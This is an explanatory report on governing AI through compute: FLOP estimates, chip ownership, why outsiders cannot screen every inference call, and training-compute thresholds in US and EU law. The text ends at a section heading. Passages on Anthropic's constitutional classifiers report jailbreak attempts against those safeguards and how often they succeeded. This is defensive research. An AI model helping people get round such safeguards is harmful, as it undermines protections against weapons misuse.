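# Compute thresholds and cloud-level enforcement in the oversight of AI

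## Compute, training, inference and the cloud

Compute, short for computing power, is what AI developers use to build their models and then to run them. Both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, and for the most capable models, specialised chips in large data centres do that arithmetic. Compute governance means policies that oversee AI through those chips. For example, a government might require a report from any developer whose training exceeds a set amount of arithmetic, or require companies that rent out chips to know who their customers are. A government could also try to control data, algorithms or finished models, but these are information, which people can copy easily.

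### Models, training runs and inference

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a network that turns an input into an output. For a language model, the input and output are text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. The computer passes text through the network, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call the first and usually largest stage pre-training, and follow it with further training that makes the model more useful.

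A training run produces a file of weights. The developer can keep the file private and sell access to the model, or publish the file so that anyone with suitable chips can run a copy. A model whose weights are published is called open-weight. Running a trained model to produce an output is called inference, and one request with its answer is one inference call.

The chips that do this work perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. Nvidia sells the best-known GPUs, while Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called TPU and Trainium respectively. A single chip is far too slow for a large training run, so operators connect thousands of them over a fast network to form a cluster that can work on one job. A cluster that runs trained models for users is called a serving cluster.

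### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal part. FLOP measures a total, such as all the operations in a training run. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a rate, such as the speed of a chip. The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one of Nvidia's older A100 chips, running at its peak rate of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The units are easy to confuse, and the difference matters in law because some rules set a limit on the total and others on the rate.

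Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains in an appendix where the 2 and the 6 come from. Passing one token through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which gives the 2. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, adding 4 per parameter and bringing the total to 6.

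The approximation leaves out some of the work, mainly the "attention" step in which the model relates tokens to one another, and it leaves out more as the text gets longer. It is still a good estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, tested it on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ given by a detailed calculation.

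The parameter count should include only the parameters the model uses on a given token, counted once for each use. A mixture-of-experts model activates only part of its network for each token, so it needs less compute per token than its size suggests. Looped models need more, because they pass each token through the same layers several times. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), an ordinary model generates text about three times faster than a looped model with the same number of parameters.

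The second rule gives about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for Llama 3.1 405B, or 4 × 10¹⁴ for a 500-token answer. The training run used roughly 90 billion times as much compute as one such answer. Because training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, a model's total inference compute overtakes its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A service that gave a billion such answers a day would reach that point in about three months, even without counting the tokens in users' questions.

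The share of the world's AI compute that goes to inference is less certain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of 80 to 90% from Nvidia and about 90% from Amazon's cloud business. Those figures date from around 2021 and describe broad fleets of machines. The share seems to be lower for a leading developer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training.

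### How many chips make a large training run

Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that appears in several legal thresholds, in 100 days. How many chips does that take?

One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster must sustain about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The usual chip for comparison is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. No cluster runs at its peak for long, because chips sit idle while data moves through memory or another calculation finishes. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50%. At 40%, each H100 provides 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the developer needs about 29,000 chips.

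At 30% utilisation, the number of chips needed rises to about 39,000, and at 50% it falls to about 23,000. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak speed, which would halve the count if utilisation stayed the same. Newer chips are also faster: one of Google's latest TPUs does the work of about 2.3 H100s. A 10²⁶ run therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of chips, and the number shrinks with each hardware generation.

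It remains an industrial undertaking. With Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling, 29,000 H100s draw about 40 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. The 500-token answer from Llama, by contrast, comes to about one second of one chip's time at the same utilisation. (In practice several chips would share the work, since the weights do not fit on one.)

### Who owns the chips

A handful of American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, converting other chips to H100s by their peak 8-bit speed. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of that total, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%,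 excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. The estimates are based on sales figures, company filings and analysts' reports, and they include some chips that had been delivered but not yet installed.

The owners fall roughly into three groups. Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out chips, and most of them also use many themselves. Specialist providers, of which CoreWeave is the best known, mainly rent out AI chips. A few developers have their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* stresses the difference between owning chips and using them, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. The table combines Epoch AI's median estimates of what five leading developers were using in December 2025 with the main sources of their chips.

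| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (90% interval) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Mostly Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

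The 29,000-chip cluster is small compared with these fleets, at under 2% of what OpenAI was using. Knowing that a company has a very large fleet is therefore little help in determining whether a particular run is under way.

The groups also overlap more than they used to. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), xAI agreed this year to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. The deal made xAI, a developer, into a compute provider as well, meaning a company that owns AI chips and rents out their use. A rule that applied to any company renting out chips would have covered xAI, which a list of today's cloud companies would have missed.

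The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI suggests that the rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, among other things. A big cluster is not necessarily used for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

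### Where oversight can attach

An enforcement point is a place in the supply of AI where an overseer can check a rule and stop a violator. Five of them recur in laws and proposals:

- The inference call. Someone, usually the company running the model, inspects individual requests and answers.
- The training run. The developer reports a run, or takes on duties, once the total passes a set number of FLOP.
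- The cluster. The rule applies to the hardware itself, measured in FLOP/s, whatever job it happens to be running.
- The customer account at a compute provider. The provider knows who is paying, how many chips they rent and for how long, and it can close the account.
- The serving cluster. The overseer looks at the machines that run a model for the public, and at how their operator manages them, without following each answer.

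The points where a regulator could monitor AI differ greatly in how much there is to watch. Popular services handle billions of inference calls, but frontier training runs are far fewer. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected only a few companies to carry them out, once or twice a year each. Monitoring at one point can also support monitoring at another. A cluster's speed multiplied by the time available gives the largest training run it could have completed, so a regulator with hardware records can check a developer's account of its training.

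### Why regulate through chips at all

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, make the fullest general case for governing AI through compute. They argue that compute matters a great deal to what frontier models can do and is unusually easy to govern, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and very few firms produce it.

A data centre for frontier AI is detectable because of its size. It can cost billions of dollars, needs permits and a large power supply, and usually shows up in satellite images.

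Excludability means that an owner can keep others from using a resource. A chip working on one job cannot do another at the same time, and whoever holds it can cut its network connection or its power. Owners of algorithms have no comparable way to stop others from using them. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method. Once weights or a research paper are public, withdrawing the original does not remove the copies.

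Chips are also easy to count, and they have published specifications. A government would struggle to measure the talent of a research team as precisely.

TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Chip design is less concentrated than people often assume. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%, but that category excludes Google's TPUs, which supply nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute.

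The case seems solid for very large installations and weaker for smaller ones. Individual chips are small enough to smuggle. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls. That is over three times the number in the worked example, though only a very small share of the world's stock. The case also depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge, concentrated clusters. Belfield acknowledges this assumption and says there would be much less reason for his proposals if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed that need.

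Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Most data centres also host non-AI work, and from outside, a training run can look much like any other heavy load. To learn more, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, a government needs the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines. This monitoring raises privacy problems that counting chips does not.

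## Why outsiders cannot oversee every inference

The most direct way to learn what an AI data centre is doing would be to have a government agency, or a cloud company that rents chips to the firm running the models, read every request and every answer. There are four objections to this: there are too many requests to read, a single request seldom reveals its purpose, reading them invades privacy, and some models run on machines that no outsider can inspect. The objection about volume is the weakest, because software can read more requests than people can, while the lack of context and the lack of access matter more.

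### How many calls there are

AI companies publish token counts more readily than request counts. In October 2026, Google's application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send requests to its models, were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is about 46 trillion tokens a day, and more than four times the rate a year earlier. The Gemini app has over a billion monthly users, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not give a daily figure. OpenAI (2025) put its API traffic at 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, when ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users. By September 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026, *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结*).

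Converting tokens to calls requires guessing the average length of a call. If it were 1,000 tokens, counting both request and answer, Google's API alone would handle about 46 billion calls a day. At 10,000 tokens, it would handle 4.6 billion. Long calls are common when software resends a whole document or conversation at each step. A billion calls a day is therefore a low estimate for the industry.

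People cannot read this much. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens, assuming the usual three-quarters of a word per token. Reading one day of Google's API traffic would take nearly 290 million people eight hours each at that speed.

A government could run its own small model over the same traffic to look for dangerous requests. A model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion FLOP per token, so processing 46 trillion tokens a day would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP daily, or roughly 11,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation. That would be a large bill for checking part of one company's traffic, but a rich government could pay it. The volume of traffic therefore rules out human readers but not software, though it is still unclear whether the model's results would be of much use to an outsider.

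### Rare harms and false alarms

A filter that is right almost every time can still be wrong about most of the calls it flags if the calls it is meant to catch are rare.

Suppose a service handles a billion calls a day and one in a million is seriously harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
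| Flagged | 990 | 999,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,999,001 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |

The filter raises about a million false alarms for 990 true ones, so a flagged call has only about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless calls that it flags, then:

Chance that a flagged call is harmful = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

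Raising the catch rate would hardly help, since even a perfect one would add only ten true alarms. The false-alarm rate matters far more, but it would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million for half of the flags to be correct. The share of correct flags also depends on *p*, which nobody knows. If one call in 10,000 were harmful, that share would be about 9%.

The filter in the example is similar to filters that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have measured. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several filters to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chats, then ran the filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to get information about weapons of mass destruction out of a model. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the best version of one filter.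 The researchers caution that their method may understate the success rate. A fixed set of old attempts is also an easier test than a person who keeps trying.

A second filter can check what the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, it would leave about 980 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, which is a manageable list. Real filters make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

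The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after a flag. If the company serving the model withholds an answer, a false alarm annoys one user, but if a government agency opens an inquiry, an official reads a stranger's conversation. In this example, officials would read about a thousand such conversations for every harmful call they found. Reviewing the flags at five minutes each would take more than 10,000 full-time reviewers.

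### One call out of context

A filter can check the text of a request but not the purpose behind it. A nurse, a novelist and someone planning an attack might use identical words to ask how a disease spreads. Code that searches a network for weaknesses is useful both to the network's owner and to someone trying to break in.

A person can also spread a harmful project over many calls, each harmless when read alone. To see the pattern, an overseer would have to link calls by user over days or weeks, possibly across several companies' models. That means collecting and keeping far more data than a call-by-call review would need, which makes the privacy problem worse.

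Automation makes single calls even less informative. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, may make hundreds of calls for one job, most of them requests like "read this file" or "run this test". Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, a survey of tools for governing AI at the inference stage, that programs often generate the requests that reach an API. Identity checks designed for a few large customers with long training jobs are hard to apply to this traffic. The account holder may also be a business whose own customers write the requests, so the company serving the model knows the business but not the person writing the request.

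Some experimental evidence suggests that context helps, at least within a single exchange. Anthropic's older system judged requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, which read the two together. Testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt (2 in 226,000 tries, compared with 13 in 695,000). This is the expected direction, though two is a small number to base a rate on. The new classifier also used 50% more compute.

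Outsiders have the least context. The company serving the model can see the earlier conversation, the account's history and often the payment details. A cloud company that only supplies the chips knows who its customer is, but that customer is the company serving the model.

### Privacy

A log of inference calls contains details of people's illnesses, legal troubles, unfinished work and trade secrets, whereas a report on a training run describes a company's project. Ansari argues that a system for monitoring requests would be legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. It is unsettled whether existing privacy law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and US sector-specific laws, would allow monitoring detailed enough to be effective, and the answer probably differs from country to country.

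It is also often unclear whose law applies. A user in one country may send a request to a company based in a second, which answers it in a data centre in a third, on chips from a vendor in a fourth. A government with clear legal authority at home would still see only part of the traffic.

A second reader seems to add real risk, even though the company serving the model already has all this text. Users chose to send their requests to the company, which has to process them in order to answer. Unlike an AI company, a government can prosecute people, and a central archive of requests from many services would attract thieves and later governments with other aims.

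Governments will probably still be interested in inference, because few countries host large training clusters but people in nearly all of them use the finished models. Ansari, drawing on work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues on where the world's cloud compute is, concludes that much of the world has effective leverage only at the inference stage.

### What the hardware gives away

An overseer who is not allowed to read the text could try monitoring the machines instead. This has some promise for large training runs but almost none for a single answer, because an answer takes far less computation than a training run.

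By the rule of thumb for inference, a model that uses 10¹¹ parameters for each token needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce a 1,000-token answer. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much compute as 500 billion such answers.

Some jobs are much bigger than one answer. An agent that worked through 10 million tokens would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is still only one fifty-millionth of the training run. (Spending more compute on each answer can also make a model more capable, which is a problem for thresholds based on training.)

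A server also generates each answer on the same chips as many others at once, and the answer does not stay on those chips afterwards. The compute an answer takes depends on its length and the size of the model, so a soup recipe and a nerve agent recipe of similar length would use about the same amount on the same model. More precise metering would not distinguish them, and Ansari found no major provider that offers energy monitoring for individual requests. An outsider can estimate from the hardware how much inference a data centre is doing, but not what it is for.

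### Models that run out of sight

All of this assumes that users reach the model through a company. With open-weight models, there may be no such company. Small models run on a laptop, and even a large one can fit on a single server. At one byte per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 405 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s. The server's owner can run the model without an account, an API or a log that anyone else could inspect.

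Ansari concludes that no shared system would let anyone monitor a model running on a private machine, and that the only fallback is to oversee the chips. He also describes networks that split one model's work among computers with different owners, possibly in different countries, so that each owner handles only a fragment of a request.

Plenty of open-weight inference takes place on commercial services, and a company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can screen requests like any other. The premise therefore implies only that no rule about inference calls can reach all of them. This limits the companies' own screening as much as a government's.

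### The companies already screen

The best objection to the argument is that the large companies that serve models do check calls, by running automated filters over their traffic. The cost of this filtering has fallen sharply.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that look for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is acceptable, such as help with college chemistry homework, and what is not, such as help making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

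*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed for inference. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's website. Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant.

The version that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 works in two stages. As a model produces each token, it also produces internal values called activations, which it normally discards. A probe, a very simple classifier, reads these activations and gives each exchange a running score. If the score passes a set level, a second, larger classifier reads the text of the request and the answer. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

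Cunningham and colleagues tested this system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in a "shadow" deployment that ran alongside the live service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The table compares the system with three other designs from the same paper.

| Design | Added compute (older system = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
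|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the extra compute at roughly 1% for traffic to its Claude Opus 4.0 model. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% in the first paper. Measured against the older system's 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The reduction in extra compute is therefore much better established than the reduction in false alarms.

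The 0.05% may also overstate the false-alarm rate, because it includes any queries that the system was right to refuse. If harmful queries are rare, the difference is small. At a billion calls a day, the system would refuse about 500,000 and send about 55 million to the second stage for checking. A company can handle that volume because no person has to review any of the calls.

Some of the savings in compute are available only to whoever runs the model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model needs about 377,000 FLOP per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs 8 billion. At 46 trillion tokens a day, the probe's arithmetic would occupy less than one H100, while the classifier would need about 11,000. A larger model would need a larger probe, but the gap would remain very large. A probe reads the model's activations,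 which exist only inside the machines running it, so a government with only a copy of the text could not use this method. It could still put a small text classifier in front of a larger one, which in the table cuts compute by almost three-quarters.

The probe also helps with shared blind spots. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less similar to a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were to each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers.

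Other companies screen for different things and in different ways, according to Ansari's review of their documentation as it stood in May 2026. Google has adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that they can call before or after the model answers. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure themselves. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers and can slow, suspend or close an account. OpenAI also has a two-tier system for biology, in which a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology.

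The claim that companies already screen therefore covers a range of practices. Some filters run on every call, while others run only if a developer switches them on. Anthropic's published costs and refusal rates are for filters covering one family of weapons. Filters for fraud or cyberattacks may not do as well, because harmful and ordinary requests look more alike in those areas.

### Customers whose data is not kept

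Companies also make exceptions for customers who do not want their data stored. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days to monitor for abuse, but according to Ansari, API customers can choose one of two alternatives. Modified Abuse Monitoring, which requires OpenAI's approval, leaves the customer's content out of those logs. Zero Data Retention does the same and also turns off the API's setting for storing responses. Google's abuse monitoring has a standard 90-day tier and a 60-day tier for certain advanced models, including some Anthropic models that Google offers through its cloud.

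Screening can still work under an agreement not to keep data. A classifier can block an answer while the model is writing it and keep no copy. But an investigator cannot later compare one call with others from the same account. Without that record, harm spread over many calls is hard to find, because each call reveals little on its own.

OpenAI now sells a product aimed at this gap, called Private Intelligence, which it announced at its developer event in September 2026. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes it as safety review without stored content, with the option of keeping the inference itself private. If it works as described, OpenAI could keep screening customers who insist on confidentiality, but outsiders would have even less to read.

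### Which tools exist

Ansari lists twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage and rates how close each is to being used. Six are for monitoring, such as counting the tokens in each request. Seven are for verification, or checking that a company's records are true. The other seven are for enforcement, including filters like Anthropic's, usage limits and the power to suspend an account.

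Ansari sorted them by reading academic papers and providers' documentation. He covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail, and Amazon more briefly. Where the evidence conflicted, he chose the more cautious rating.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider has the underlying technology in production | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs integration or scaling up, over about 2 to 3 years | 2 |
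| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing, and may take about 5 to 10 years | 2 |
| Speculative | An academic idea with no working version in production | 1 |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms get the top rating, but that rating means only that a commercial product contains the technical basis for the mechanism, not that a regulator could rely on the result. "Capability-evaluation reporting", for example, gets the top rating because providers offer tools that produce test reports, though a third party could not confirm from the reports alone that the results were reported honestly.

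To check the ratings, a second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and being one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Ansari warns against reading much into a sample of seven.

More importantly, he finds that readiness depends on the deployer cooperating, meaning that the company running the model follows its stated procedures and reports honestly. He rates none of the twenty as adequate against a government that runs models on its own hardware and does not want to cooperate.

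The gaps in the list also fall where an outsider most needs help. Three of the five mechanisms that are not yet deployable would give outsiders technical proof of what a model had done:

- A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that can prove which program it ran without revealing the data. Ansari rates it near-term. Cloud companies already sell the hardware, but the main model APIs do not offer it.
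- A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, again without revealing either the request or the weights. Researchers have done this for small models. For frontier models the extra computation is still far too expensive.
- A certificate attached to each answer would tie it to a model, a request and a secure chip. It exists only in research.

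Until tools like these are in use, an outsider who wants to know what happened in a given call has to trust the company's account or read the text.

Whether a cloud company is an outsider depends on whether it helps serve the model. When Google offers Anthropic's models through its own cloud, it runs its own check for abusive images in addition to Anthropic's filters, because it is helping to serve the model. It has no such role when it only rents out the chips. Automated screening is routine for the company serving the model, but reviewing each call is impractical for a cloud company that only rents out chips, as it is for a government, mainly because they lack the text, the context and the legal basis to do so.

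## Training-compute thresholds and how the count is made

A government that oversees training runs instead of inference calls usually picks them out with a training-compute threshold. Lawmakers choose a number of FLOP, and a model or its developer falls under the rule once the compute used in training exceeds that number:

*C* > *T*

Here *T* is the threshold and *C* is the total computation that the law treats as training. Public debate is mostly about *T*, but the definition of *C* also matters, because two carefully written sets of counting rules can put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold.

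### A filter or a limit

A compute threshold can determine who has to report to a government or have a model examined, or it can determine what nobody may build. Compute is counted the same way for both uses, but mistakes are far more serious when the threshold sets a ban. A reporting rule that covers a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork for the developer, while a ban prevents the model from being built, so nobody learns that it was harmless. The laws below all use thresholds to set reporting, testing and safety duties, and none forbids a training run because of its size.

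Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter, largely for practical reasons. A developer can calculate training compute easily and estimate it before training starts, but can test capabilities only once the model is finished and count users only once it is released. Cutting compute to stay under the threshold usually makes the model weaker, so a developer gains little by it. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford training runs of that size.

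They also call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. They conclude that regulators should use the threshold to choose which models to examine more closely, then use tests of the model itself to decide which safety measures its developer must keep. A regulator could require precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided it can lift them if they prove unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes much the same view.

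This seems the right way to use a rough measure, but someone has to carry out the second-stage examinations, or the filter produces only a list of large models.

### The laws and where they stand

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first threshold to take effect. It required companies to tell the US government about any current or planned training above 10²⁶ operations, explain how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. The order also set a separate threshold for computing clusters.

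President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, xAI's Grok 3, came out a month later, according to the Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 article *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The order's main threshold therefore never applied to a released model, although the duty to report planned runs could have applied earlier.

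The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties also apply to foreign companies and to open-weight models.

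A provider can contest the presumption, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider. The guidelines are not binding, though they describe how the Commission will enforce the Act. The provider can submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It cannot argue that its safety measures have removed the risk, because the Commission treats those measures as part of what the law already requires. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

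Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. The Commission expects them to estimate their training compute before the main pre-training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate falls below the threshold, they must keep tracking the compute they use. Erben and colleagues agree that a developer can be confident of its estimate shortly before pre-training begins. There is no model to test at that point, so they suggest a fuller report after training and another once the model is final.

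The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as "general-purpose", which brings duties on documentation and copyright. This is only an indicator, and a system that just transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for this work, has relied mainly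 on technical discussions with companies. The office keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

The EU may change its compute threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The EU amended the AI Act that summer, with changes that applied from 27 July according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A month later, the Center for Data Innovation still gave the threshold as 10²⁵.

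The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and signed that September, returned to the American figure. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, a developer cannot avoid the law by switching to whole-number arithmetic. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model that covers, among other things, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who raise serious concerns.

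Heavier duties begin when a frontier developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These "large" developers must also:

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- publish summaries of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part
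- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months

The penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, which must meet a revenue threshold as well as the compute threshold. Only the state's Attorney General can seek them. A company below the revenue threshold that trained a 10²⁶-operation model would have duties under the law but would face none of these penalties for ignoring them.

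According to the Center for Data Innovation, the original version of New York's RAISE Act included a minimum compute cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, match California's definition. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, confirms that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted their laws.

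| Rule | Threshold | Main consequence of crossing it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological-sequence models) | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risks | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
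| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports | Enacted, then amended in March |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Would add a federal definition of a frontier model | Still a draft in August |

American lawmakers have therefore largely settled on one definition, though it may change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the threshold, which stays at 10²⁶ until it does. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

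### What goes into the count

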